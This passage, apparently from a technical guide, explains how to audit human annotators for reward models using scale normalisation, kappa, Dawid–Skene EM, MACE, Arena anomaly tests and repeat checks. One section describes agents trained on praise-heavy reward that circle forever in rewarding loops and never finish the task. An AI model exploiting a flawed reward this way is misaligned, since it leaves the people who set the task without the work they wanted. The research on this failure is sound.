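Sometimes the task itself leads annotators to rate at the ends of the scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge questions that reviewers ask about research papers. In a pilot, annotators rated each question from 1 to 5 on three criteria: how much thought it takes to answer, whether it cites specific evidence from the paper, and whether it engages with the paper's content. When a quarter of the annotations were done, over 85 per cent of the ratings were 1s or 5s. In the final study, annotators rated each criterion 0 or 1, which Sharma and colleagues say was meant to reduce ambiguity.

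Carelessness is an unlikely explanation here, because the annotators were the researchers. A question either cites evidence from the paper or doesn't, so the middle of the scale may have had little meaning. The outputs also differed greatly. In the final study, questions by human reviewers passed each test roughly half the time, while those by one language model, Qwen2.5-32B, passed 1 or 2 per cent of the time. The binary scale still discards whatever information the remaining ratings of 2, 3 and 4 contained.

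Comparisons that record strength of preference can have a scale problem too. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, describe a platform where volunteers compare online videos by moving a slider from 0 (the left video is far better) to 100 (the right one is). They chose comparisons partly because they feared that contributors would abuse the extremes of a rating scale, or use the same value to mean different things. But of two contributors who had judged similar videos, one still stayed close to "indifferent" and the other went towards the extremes.

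Hoang and colleagues took this as a difference in rating style, not in judgement. That is hard to confirm with only two people, who judged similar but not necessarily identical pairs. Either way, each of the cautious contributor's comparisons had much less influence. In the formula Tournesol then used, a slider left at 50 had the same effect as no answer. When two videos started with equal scores, a slider at 55 pushed their scores apart a tenth as strongly as a slider at 100.

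People can score the same chatbot reply very differently. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to rate replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. In the 40 cases where different participants rated the same reply to the same prompt, the highest and lowest scores differed by 35.4 points on average.

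That gap is very large. If everyone had picked a point on the slider at random, the average gap would have been about 42, given how many people rated each reply. But 26 of the 40 cases had only two participants, and many of the prompts were greetings. Imprecise use of the slider explains little of the gap, since a single participant's scores for duplicate replies differed by only 5.8 points on average.

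The 35.4 points reflect both scale habits and real disagreement. When one chatbot answered "yes" to "Does God exist?", three participants gave it 71, 17 and 17, and they may well have disagreed about the answer. Three others gave 24, 100 and 1 to a polite reply to "Hello", probably because they had different ideas of what the slider was for rather than such different views of a greeting.

Kirk and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two imaginary participants, an optimist who gives two replies 75 and 70 and a pessimist who gives them 20 and 5. The pessimist may use the scale differently, or may belong to a community whose questions chatbots answer badly, in which case the low scores are accurate. Kirk and colleagues conclude that they can't use their data to tell these explanations apart. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so they seldom rated the same replies, and it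 is impossible to calculate how lenient each participant was without shared replies.

Leniency can also come from the way an interface presents an item. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collected new ratings of PRISM replies. People who read the replies scored them, on average, within half a point of the original participants. People who heard them as audio scored them about 7 points higher than the original participants. An auditor who compared annotators across the two formats would mistake the effect of the audio for generosity.

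### Trainers who mostly give praise

One-sided ratings have a longer history in research on agents that people train step by step. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments between 2008 and 2014, with agents far simpler than current ones. The best-known figures come from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), in which Knox and Stone looked back at two of their experiments with TAMER. In one, 27 people taught an agent to play Tetris, and in the other, 19 taught a simulated car to climb a hill by rocking back and forth.

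Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. The eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than criticism too. Knox and Stone also cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 people gave mostly positive reward during the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst.

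A surplus of praise can trap an agent in a loop. Many training methods use a discount factor, γ, which sets how much future reward counts, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. If the agent can go round in a circle that earns an average reward of r per step, the value of circling forever is:

r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

In an example from Knox and Stone's *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), circling is worth 50 when r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. The shortest route to the goal in the maze they used for later experiments takes 19 steps. If a trainer gives +1 for each step, the route is worth only 17.4, because reaching the goal ends the session and the reward. The agent therefore does better by circling forever, even though the trainer gives twice as much reward for each step towards the goal. With γ = 0.7, the route is worth 3.3 and the circle 1.7, so the agent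 goes to the goal.

In their 2012 experiments, Knox and Stone took the reward models learned from the 19 car trainers and trained new agents on them with no discounting (γ = 1). All 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and the five agents the researchers watched were all going round in loops. In a separate maze experiment, 35 of 42 trainers produced a reward model that contained at least one rewarding loop. Only two thirds of the 42 had given mostly positive reward, and half of those who had given mostly negative reward also created a loop. The overall balance of a trainer's reward is therefore an unreliable warning sign, because negative reward elsewhere in the maze doesn't cancel positive reward along a loop.

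In their 2014 paper, Knox and Stone recommend either heavily discounting future reward or sending the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal, so that success no longer cuts off the reward. Sending the agent back reduced the problem and in some cases solved it, but it worked less well for agents that mainly updated their estimates for places near their current position.

Praise for poor play needn't mean that the trainer wasn't watching. Trainers may want to encourage the agent, or reward a move for being better than the last one. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot trying to pick up a soft toy, half of them clear failures. Several participants said things like the robot "is trying his best". They gave on average 1.71 times as much positive as negative feedback to a robot with a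 plain face and 2.65 times as much to one with a cute face, though the difference was not statistically significant. (Eggers and colleagues also write that 17 per cent of Knox and Stone's Tetris participants praised terrible play. That is eight out of all 46 trainers. Out of the 27 who taught Tetris, it is 30 per cent.)

To counter the surplus of positive feedback, Eggers and colleagues randomly changed some of it to negative when a person kept praising bad actions. In a small game, this version of TAMER scored better than the ordinary one when two thirds of the feedback was positive. But the method uses the game's own score to identify bad actions, and developers mostly turn to human feedback when they have no such score.

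Trainers in several TAMER studies also gave plenty of feedback early in training and very little later, according to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020). They may have become bored, or they may have stopped commenting because the agent was behaving well, as the designers of COACH assume. In an earlier experiment, Knox and co-authors made the agent perform worse whenever feedback slowed down, and the trainers gave more of it. This supports the second explanation, since at least some of the quiet trainers must still have been watching.

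### Correcting for scale habits

Auditors who suspect a scale habit can adjust the ratings instead of removing the annotator. The most common adjustment is to centre and scale each person's ratings:

z = (x − x̄) / s

Here x is a rating, x̄ is the annotator's own average and s is their standard deviation. D's 5s become +1 and D's 1s become −1. C's ratings of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 1.34, 0.55, −0.24, −1.02 and −1.81. The two annotators' ratings are now on a similar scale, so D's no longer dominate an average.

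Centring erases any real difference in average quality between the batches annotators saw. Suppose one annotator rates a batch of good replies 4, 5, 4, 5 and another rates a batch of terrible ones 1, 2, 1, 2. After centring, both sets of ratings become −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, so a terrible reply rated 2 gets the same score as a good one rated 5. Assigning replies at random helps if batches are large. If replies vary in quality as much as C's ratings do, the average quality of a random batch typically differs from the overall average by 0.40 points for a batch of ten and 0.13 for a batch of 100.

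If annotators share items, subtracting each person's leniency is safer than subtracting their average score, because leniency already accounts for which items they rated. But it still erases real disagreement. If Kirk and colleagues' pessimist gives low scores because chatbots serve the pessimist's community badly, either correction removes the evidence of that.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes separate problems. It removes strength of feeling, so an annotator who sees huge differences between replies ends up with the same spread as one who sees small differences. It can't be applied to A, whose standard deviation is zero, and when the standard deviation is close to zero, it turns small deviations into extreme scores. If an annotator gives ninety-nine 4s and a single 3, the 3 becomes −9.95, so one stray click outweighs any judgement C made.

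Centring a trainer's scores by subtracting their average doesn't affect comparisons between scores, but it can change what an agent learns from step-by-step reward in a task that ends. It could turn a loop's total reward from positive to negative, so that an agent stuck repeating the loop would learn to leave it. But if centring makes the reward for nearly every step negative, the agent may prefer to end the session as soon as possible, even by failing.

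Converting scores to ranks is a simpler solution. The optimist's 75 and 70 and the pessimist's 20 and 5 both become "first reply better", which removes the difference in scale but also the information that the pessimist thought both replies were terrible. Ranks also turn tiny slider movements into preferences, so Kirk and colleagues suggest counting a reply as the winner only if its score is higher by more than a threshold of between 5 and 10 points. Scale habits then affect the results again, because a threshold of 5 turns the optimist's preference into a tie but keeps the pessimist's.

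Statisticians can instead model each annotator's use of the scale directly. They assume that every item has a hidden quality q, and that each annotator has personal cut-points that divide quality into ratings. On a five-point scale there are four cut-points, c₁ to c₄, and the probability of a rating of k or lower is:

P(rating ≤ k) = σ(cₖ − q)

σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. C's cut-points would be well spread out, while D's would all sit close together, between the qualities that C scores 3 and 4. A 5 from D then means only that the reply is above that line, which is the right conclusion. A's cut-points would move so far apart that a 4 fits any quality, and A's ratings would stop affecting the estimates. Hoang and colleagues call for a related solution in Tournesol, with parameters that the system learns for each contributor.

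Fitting the model takes a lot of data, since ten ratings are far too few to estimate four cut-points. It also takes either shared items or random assignment, because otherwise a harsh annotator looks the same as one who was given a poor batch. Even then, the model attributes every lasting difference in level to habit, so the pessimist's cut-points would shift to fit the low scores whether or not the chatbots deserved them. The model also doesn't account for annotators like B, whose ratings vary normally but have nothing to do with the replies. Unless the statistician adds a measure of reliability for each annotator, B's ratings count as much as C's.

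It usually makes sense to keep the raw ratings alongside any adjusted version and check whether the conclusions change. Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 language models with raw scores and again with normalised ones, and got practically the same order. Participants had rated randomly chosen models, so generous and harsh scores were spread across all the models. A reward model is more vulnerable to these differences between raters, because it learns from scores for individual replies, and in PRISM most replies have a score from only one person.

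## How is an annotator checked against other annotators?

An auditor who sees only one person's answers can't tell B, who cycled through the scale without reading, from C, who read every reply. Other people's ratings of the same replies supply the missing information. The simplest way to use them is the mean absolute difference:

d = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − mᵢ|

As in the formula for leniency, xᵢ is the annotator's rating and mᵢ is the others' mean. The vertical bars drop the minus signs, so a rating two points above the others' mean no longer cancels one that is two points below it.

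| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 1.03 | 1.77 | 0.90 | 1.77 |
| Correlation with the others' mean | none | −0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

C has the smallest difference, as you would hope. A's is only slightly larger, even though A gave ten 4s without reading, because a moderate rating is seldom very far from the average of several people's ratings. B and D get the same score, as they did for leniency. D's ratings are all 1s and 5s, so they are far from almost any average.

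The correlation ignores the level and spread of the ratings, so it separates D from B easily. It still can't score A. C's correlation with the other three annotators is only 0.49 because two of them never looked at the replies. C's correlation with D alone is 0.87.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

When annotators answer by choosing a category, auditors count how often their answers match. Suppose a reliable annotator checks 100 replies for factual errors and finds errors in ten of them. A second annotator answers "no error" every time. A third reads the replies, correctly flags seven of the ten with errors, and wrongly flags ten others.

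| | Always "no error" | Reads the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reliable annotator | 90% | 87% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90% | 76% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.45 |

On raw agreement, the person who read nothing wins. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own overall rate of "yes" and "no" but assigned those answers at random. The reliable annotator says "error" 10 per cent of the time and the third annotator 17 per cent, so pₑ = 0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.764, and κ = (0.87 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.45. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. An annotator who always gives the same answer gets a kappa of 0 with anyone whose answers vary.

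Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. The third annotator catches 70 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 11 per cent of sound replies. At those rates, their kappa would be 0.59 if half of the replies contained errors, but 0.17 if only 2 per cent did. An auditor who applies a fixed cut-off for kappa could therefore judge the same annotator adequate in one batch and careless in another.

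Ba and colleagues warn that spammers can raise kappa as well, by agreeing without any shared judgement. For example, if two annotators both cycle through the ratings 1 to 5 on the same items in the same order, they agree on every item. Chance predicts 20 per cent agreement, so their kappa is 1.

Every agreement measure has a more basic problem. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, point out that removing the annotator who agrees least with the others always raises overall agreement, whatever the quality of that person's work. Agreement scores therefore provide no basis for deciding when to stop, and repeating the process would eventually leave only one annotator.

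### Dawid and Skene's procedure

An auditor who knew the right answers could work out which annotators were reliable, and vice versa. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate both together when neither is known. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, treat this method as the foundation of most later ones.

Suppose five annotators, E to I, check ten replies for factual errors. Replies 1 to 5 contain errors and the rest don't, but the auditor doesn't know this. E, F and G read the replies, and each misses one error. H and I answer "no" for every reply.

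| Replies | E | F | G | H | I | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 60% |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no | no | 40% |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | no | 40% |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | no | no | 40% |
| 6 to 10 | no | no | no | no | no | 0% |

A majority vote finds the errors in replies 1 and 2 and misses the other three. Dawid and Skene's procedure runs as follows.

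1. **Guess the right answers.** The share of "yes" votes serves as a first estimate of the probability that a reply contains an error. These probabilities add up to 2.4, so about 24 per cent of replies seem to contain one.
2. **Estimate each annotator's error rates from that guess.** Sensitivity is the probability of saying "yes" when the right answer is yes. E said "yes" to replies 1, 2, 4 and 5, so E's sensitivity is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 2.4 = 0.83. Specificity is the probability of saying "no" when the right answer is no, and the same method gives E 0.74. F and G get the same figures. H and I have a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1.
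3. **Update the right answers with Bayes' rule.** If reply 3 contains an error, the probability of E's "no" and the two "yes" answers from F and G is 0.17 × 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.116. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.74 × 0.26 × 0.26 = 0.051. H and I would have said "no" in either case, so they multiply both figures by 1. The new probability of an error is 0.24 × 0.116 / (0.24 × 0.116 + 0.76 × 0.051) = 0.42.
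4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.**

For replies 3, 4 and 5, the probability of an error rises from 40 per cent to 42, 60, 81 and then 96 per cent. The procedure finds all five errors. It estimates the sensitivity of E, F and G at about 0.79, close to the actual 0.8, since each caught four of the five errors. It has no advance information that H and I are careless, but it stops counting their answers once its estimates show that they would answer "no" whether or not a reply contained an error.

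Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation–maximisation, or EM. With more than two options, each annotator gets a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each possible right answer and a column for each answer the annotator might give. For a five-point scale it has 25 cells, so 1,000 annotators need 25,000 estimates (20,000 given that each row adds up to 1). Ibrahim and colleagues describe simpler versions for when data are scarce. The simplest gives each annotator a single number, the probability of being right, and spreads the mistakes evenly over the wrong answers. More complex versions also estimate how difficult each item is.

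The procedure assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so once you know the right answer, one annotator's mistake doesn't help you predict another's. The result also depends on the starting guess, because EM can converge on a solution that isn't the best one. Every solution has a mirror image that fits the data equally well, in which the inferred "yes" and "no" answers are swapped and every careful annotator is nearly always wrong. Starting from the votes makes EM more likely to reach the version in which most annotators are right.

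### Raykar and Yu's spammer score

Error rates also show whether someone is a spammer, whose answers don't depend on the item. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turn those rates into a score. The probability of a "yes" is the sensitivity when the right answer is yes, and 1 − specificity when it is no. For a spammer these are equal, so sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. The score measures how far an annotator is from that point:

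S = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

An annotator who always says "yes" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and scores 0. One who says "yes" to a random 70 per cent of items has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, and also scores 0. An annotator with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 scores (0.9 + 0.8 − 1)² = 0.49, and a perfect one scores 1. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how common each right answer is.

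Because of the square, an annotator with a sensitivity of 0.1 and a specificity of 0.2 also scores 0.49. This person is usually wrong, perhaps because they read the scale backwards, but their answers are useful once reversed. Raykar and Yu don't count such people as spammers, and note that EM reverses their answers automatically.

With more than two options, a spammer's confusion matrix has identical rows. Raykar and Yu give an example with three options:

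| Right answer | Says 1 | Says 2 | Says 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Mathematicians say that such a matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. In a confusion matrix every row adds up to 1, so the multiples must all be 1 and the rows must be equal. The general score adds up the squared differences between every pair of rows:

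S = 1/(K(K − 1)) × Σ_(c<c′) Σₖ (a_ck − a_c′k)²

K is the number of options, and a_ck is the probability that the annotator answers k when the right answer is c. The fraction in front scales the score so that a perfect annotator gets 1.

If you take C's ratings as correct, A, who rates everything 4, scores 0. D scores 0.60, because D separates good replies from bad ones but rates all the replies within each group the same. An annotator who rates everything one point higher than C, up to the maximum of 5, scores 0.90, so shifting the scale lowers the score only a little.

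B scores 0.62, slightly better than D. With enough ratings B's score would fall to about 0, but with only ten ratings spread over 25 cells, the rows differ by chance. The auditor needs many ratings per person, including several for each right answer, before a score like this is reliable.

### MACE

Hovy and colleagues' MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) uses fewer numbers to describe each annotator. For each item, the annotator makes a real attempt with probability θ and gives the right answer. Otherwise they ignore the item and draw an answer from a personal distribution ξ, which might be "always the first option" or an even spread. The probability of answering k when the right answer is t is:

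P(k | t) = θ × [k = t] + (1 − θ) × ξₖ

The bracket is 1 if k is the right answer and 0 if it isn't. An annotator who makes a real attempt on 70 per cent of replies and says "no error" to the rest will catch 70 per cent of errors and never raise a false alarm. Their Raykar–Yu score is (0.7 + 1 − 1)² = 0.49, which is θ². The score equals θ² for any ξ and any number of options, because the personal habit adds the same amount to every row and cancels when you subtract one row from another.

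MACE seems to cover spammers who answer at random, although Ba and colleagues describe it as covering only those who favour one answer. Its ξ can be spread evenly across the answers, and Hovy and colleagues tested it on simulated annotators who answered at random. However, MACE ignores the order of answers, so it would treat B's cycle as a series of random draws.

MACE assumes that any annotator who tries gets the answer right. Hovy and colleagues admit this is unrealistic but accept it to keep the model small enough to estimate without known answers. With ratings, the assumption penalizes annotators who have their own habits in using the scale. D gave the same score as C on only three replies out of ten, so MACE would treat at least seven of D's careful ratings as made without trying.

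Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three sets of crowd answers, using correct answers supplied by experts. The workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, how two events were related in time, and which meaning of a word was intended. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the share of items a worker got right.

| Measure | Sentences | Events | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
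| Raw agreement | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE, basic version | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| MACE, with prior assumptions | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last row assumes that most annotators either try nearly always or hardly ever. Kappa does worst when nearly everyone is right and most answers fall on a few labels, as happened in the word-meaning task. Adding the prior assumptions also helped most on that task.

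The gain was much smaller for the answers themselves. MACE recovered 93 per cent of the right answers about sentences, against 90 per cent for a majority vote. For events the figures were 94 and 93 per cent, and for word meanings both methods reached 99 per cent. MACE is therefore more useful for auditing workers than for choosing the best label for each item, where it may add little when most workers are good.

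### CrowdTruth

Dawid and Skene's procedure and MACE both assume that each item has one right answer. CrowdTruth, which Lora Aroyo, Chris Welty and colleagues developed, does not, and treats disagreement as a possible sign that an item is ambiguous. It scores each item's clarity by how much workers agree on it, and each worker by how much they agree with others. Clear items count for more in the worker scores, and reliable workers count for more in the clarity scores, so CrowdTruth recomputes both until they stop changing.

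In a simplified example, five items are clear and have a weight of 1, and five are ambiguous and have a weight of 0.4. One worker agrees with the others on all the clear items and one ambiguous item. A second worker agrees with the others on one clear item and all the ambiguous ones. Both have a raw agreement of 60 per cent, but the first worker's weighted agreement is (5 + 0.4) / 7 = 77 per cent and the second's is (1 + 2) / 7 = 43 per cent.

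This is a sensible way to treat someone who differs from the group only where the group is divided. But the clarity scores come from the same workers, so if several of them give the same answer to everything, the items on which others happen to agree with them will look especially clear.

### Chatbot Arena's test for anomalous voters

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type any question, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. Different users may never see the same pair of answers, so an auditor can't compare their votes item by item. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead compare each vote with all earlier votes on the same pair of models.

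A fixed list determines which model counts as first and which as second, whatever their places on the screen. A vote is 0 if the first model wins and 1 if the second does. For each new vote Hᵢ, the test calculates a p-value:

pᵢ = (1 + number of earlier votes that are at least Hᵢ) / (1 + number of earlier votes)

Suppose a pair has 99 earlier votes, four of them for the second model. A new vote for the second model gets p = (1 + 4) / 100 = 0.05. A new vote for the first model, coded as 0, gets p = 1 because all 99 earlier votes are at least 0.

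The test then combines the user's votes with a formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher. After j votes, it calculates:

M_j = −2 Σ log pᵢ

With the natural logarithm, a p-value of 1 adds nothing to M_j and one of 0.05 adds 6.0. The test flags the user if M_j reaches the value that a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom would exceed with probability α/5. α is the false-alarm rate the auditor will accept, and it is divided by 5, a Bonferroni correction, because the test checks each user five times. The test picks the five checkpoints at random between the 1st and 100th vote, so that users cannot anticipate a check and behave well just before it.

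With α = 0.1, the threshold after ten votes is 35.0. Six votes with a p-value of 0.05 each add up to 35.9, so a user who backed such an unpopular model in six of their first ten votes would fail a check at that point.

The formula works much less well for evenly matched models. The threshold assumes that an honest voter's p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, in which case each vote adds 2 on average. But if each model wins half the time, a vote for the first adds nothing and a vote for the second adds only 1.4. After 50 votes, an honest user has an M of about 35, while the threshold is 131. Someone who always clicks left also gets about 35, because the second model appears on the left half the time. Even someone who voted for the second model every time would reach only 69. The test can therefore catch people who keep choosing models that hardly anyone else prefers, but the side test is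 better for finding people who always click left.

Chiang and colleagues tried the method on 50 users in an early trial. They picked out 25 anomalous users by hand, people who had typed "hi" a hundred times, for example, or entered garbled text. They also drew 25 normal users at random from those with at least 50 votes, after checking that their questions looked genuine. At α = 0.1 the results were:

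| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 |

The flags were right 93 per cent of the time, but the test found only 52 per cent of the anomalous users. Chiang and colleagues report a "90% true positive and 60-70% true negative rate". Their figures appear to be the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14) and the share of unflagged users who were normal (24 of 36). By the usual definitions, the true positive rate is 52 per cent and the true negative rate is 96 per cent.

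The share of correct flags is also high because half of the users in the trial were anomalous. If 2 per cent of 1,000 users were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, the test would flag about ten of them and 39 normal users, so only a fifth of its flags would be correct. This estimate is uncertain because the false-alarm rate comes from one wrongly flagged user among 25 normal ones. Chiang and colleagues found that the anomalous users whom the test missed did not behave oddly all the time. The researchers had also chosen these users by their questions, and someone who types "hi" a hundred times may still vote sincerely on the replies.

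Other platforms have adopted the test. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers vote on models' answers to questions about scientific literature. The site is open to the public, but as of January 2026 its leaderboard counted only votes from users who had passed the Arena test and agreed to the terms of use. Three of the paper's authors reviewed a sample of community votes and felt able to judge 133 of them. They considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 (9 per cent) wrong. That error rate is respectable for volunteers, but it doesn't show how much the test contributed, because the reviewers didn't compare these votes with votes from before the filter.

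### When the other annotators are a poor guide

All these methods use other annotators as a substitute for the truth, so they work only if most annotators are right, or at least agree with one another when they are careful. They also require enough shared items to distinguish real agreement from chance. For example, an annotator who flips a coin on ten yes/no items will match an annotator who makes no mistakes on eight or more of them about 5 per cent of the time. Many reward datasets have no shared items, because a second opinion on each comparison doubles the cost.

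Chatbot Arena avoids this problem by pooling votes on the same two models, but it still needs several votes from each user. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 243,000 votes, an average of 2.7 each. A user who casts only three votes will usually leave before the first checkpoint.

Careless annotators can often be identified even when they are the majority, provided they are careless in different ways. Raykar and Yu simulated five good annotators, whose sensitivity and specificity lay between 0.65 and 0.85, and added up to 100 spammers, who answered at random. Their algorithm, SpEM, treats each annotator as a spammer unless there is evidence otherwise, and removes spammers as it runs. With 100 items it identified almost 90 per cent of the spammers, against about 40 per cent for ordinary EM with a simple cut-off. Random answers agree only by chance, so the agreement among even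 five good annotators is detectable. But when each annotator answered only a few of the items, SpEM estimated the right answers no better than a majority vote did.

Annotators who share a shortcut are far more dangerous. Suppose six out of ten annotators always choose the longer reply without reading either one. The six always agree, while the four who read the replies agree only most of the time. Dawid and Skene's procedure would probably treat the longer reply as correct, and rate the six as perfectly accurate and the other four as less accurate. It assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, and under that assumption the best explanation for six people always agreeing is that they are right.

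The third difficulty is that many reward annotations have no single right answer. When Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to check answers carefully against outside sources, the students agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time in one set of comparisons and 79 per cent in another. The researchers attribute most of the remaining disagreement to questions without a correct answer. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, distinguish two reasons why careful people differ about, say, whether a comment is toxic. They may draw the line between toxic and acceptable in different places, which pairwise comparisons avoid, or they may give different weight to features such as swearing, which remains a problem even with comparisons.

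Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer formal replies and 40 per cent prefer casual ones, and everyone applies their taste consistently. A careful annotator from the smaller group agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 40 per cent of the time, while someone who flips a coin agrees 50 per cent of the time. An auditor who removes the people with the lowest agreement will therefore remove the careful minority before the coin-flippers.

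The more elaborate models also handle this annotator badly. MACE can only treat answers that differ from the right one as a failure to try, so it would give the annotator a θ of about 0. The Raykar–Yu score does distinguish the minority annotator, who gets 1, from the coin-flipper, who gets 0. But it does so by treating the minority annotator as someone who is always wrong, and EM would then reverse their answers and count them as evidence for formal replies.

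In *Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2017) tried to distinguish careless annotators from serious ones with unusual reactions. The annotators reported their emotional reactions to images. These reactions have no right answer, so the model uses only whether pairs of annotators agree. It describes each annotator by their reliability, which is the probability that they answer seriously, and their regularity, which is how often they agree with other people's serious answers. An annotator with high reliability and low regularity probably takes the task seriously but often feels differently from others.

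The model separates careless annotators from serious ones using both how often each person agrees with others and how often others agree with them. If a person answers carelessly, others agree with them only as often as chance predicts. If they answer seriously, people who usually agree with serious answers should agree with theirs more often than chance predicts. Ye and colleagues stress that this takes the whole dataset, because a wide spread of reactions to one image may just mean the image is controversial. The method should work for someone whose reactions are unusual on some images and ordinary on others. But a person whose taste nobody shares would still look careless, since others would agree with them no more often than chance predicts.

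## Does an annotator give the same answer twice?

Auditors can avoid penalising unusual taste by comparing each annotator's answers with their earlier ones. An annotator who prefers casual replies and reads the replies should pick the casual one again when the same pair comes back an hour later, even if few people agree with them. Someone who chooses at random will pick the same reply only half the time. This check doesn't require known right answers or a second annotator, but the developer has to include repeated pairs in the task.

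### Ways of asking again

The simplest version shows an annotator the same item later in the session, or in another session. Repeat consistency is the share of these items that get the same answer both times:

repeat consistency = repeated items with matching answers / all repeated items

People rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest counting two scores on a 100-point scale as a match if they are within about 15 points of each other. Someone who moves the slider at random will match about 28 per cent of the time by that standard.

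For comparisons, the developer can also show the same pair again with left and right swapped. The table shows how often each annotator would choose the same output both times.

| How the annotator chooses | Same sides | Sides swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both and clearly prefers one | 100% | 100% |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Reads both, finds them equally good and picks one at random | 50% | 50% |

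Swapping the sides also helps detect annotators who click left by default only some of the time. Suppose an annotator reads 60 per cent of pairs, always prefers output A when they do, and clicks left on the rest. They will choose the same output again on 76 per cent of plain repeats but only 60 per cent of swapped ones.

The last two rows are identical, so an auditor can't tell an annotator who answers at random from a careful one who is torn between the two responses. Repeats therefore work best on pairs with a clear difference in quality.

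On closer pairs, repeats can show whether a Bradley–Terry probability reflects disagreement between annotators or inconsistency within each one, which a single answer per person can't show. Suppose the model gives A a 73 per cent chance of beating B. If 73 per cent of annotators firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, everyone will repeat their choice. If each annotator instead chooses A with probability 0.73 each time, they will give the same answer twice only 61 per cent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

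Developers can also present the same content in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of asking for steps to "hack a computer" and asking for steps to gain unauthorised access to a computer system. The new wording mustn't change the content. Asking whether a reply is "accurate and complete" instead of "accurate" adds a second criterion, so an annotator could reasonably answer differently.

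Ghafouri and colleagues take different answers to an identical item as a sign that the annotator has no opinion, and different answers to a reworded item as a sign that the annotator is reacting to particular words. They also take different answers after a swap as a sign of satisficing, such as settling for the first acceptable option. These are reasonable first guesses, but an annotator who has stopped reading could fail all three checks, and consistent answers could come from someone who misunderstands the question the same way each time.

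### Why a constant annotator passes

Annotator A, who rates every reply 4, has a repeat consistency of 100 per cent. So does anyone who keeps a slider between 70 and 84 all session, given the 15-point allowance. An auditor who relied on repeats alone would rank both above Annotator C, who reads everything but sometimes hesitates between a 3 and a 4.

To interpret how often an annotator's repeats match, an auditor can compare that rate with how often the annotator gives two different replies the same score. C did so in 6 of 45 pairs, or 13 per cent. If C's repeats match 80 per cent of the time, C is clearly responding to the replies. A's repeats match 100 per cent of the time, but A gave every reply the same score, so the repeats provide no evidence that A read anything.

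B, who cycles through the scores 1 to 5, can pass even this test. If the developer shows the same ten replies twice in the same order, B gives each reply the same score both times, and B's ratings look as varied as C's. Varying the gap between a reply and its repeat prevents this, because B's two scores then match only about one time in five.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that annotators don't just remember their answers. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even 15 repeats at 8 per cent requires each person to judge nearly 200 items. With 20 repeated comparisons, an annotator who picks at random will give the same answer on 15 or more only 2 per cent of the time, while one who is 90 per cent consistent will do so 99 per cent of the time. They estimate that repeating 5 per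 cent of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

### Identical replies in PRISM

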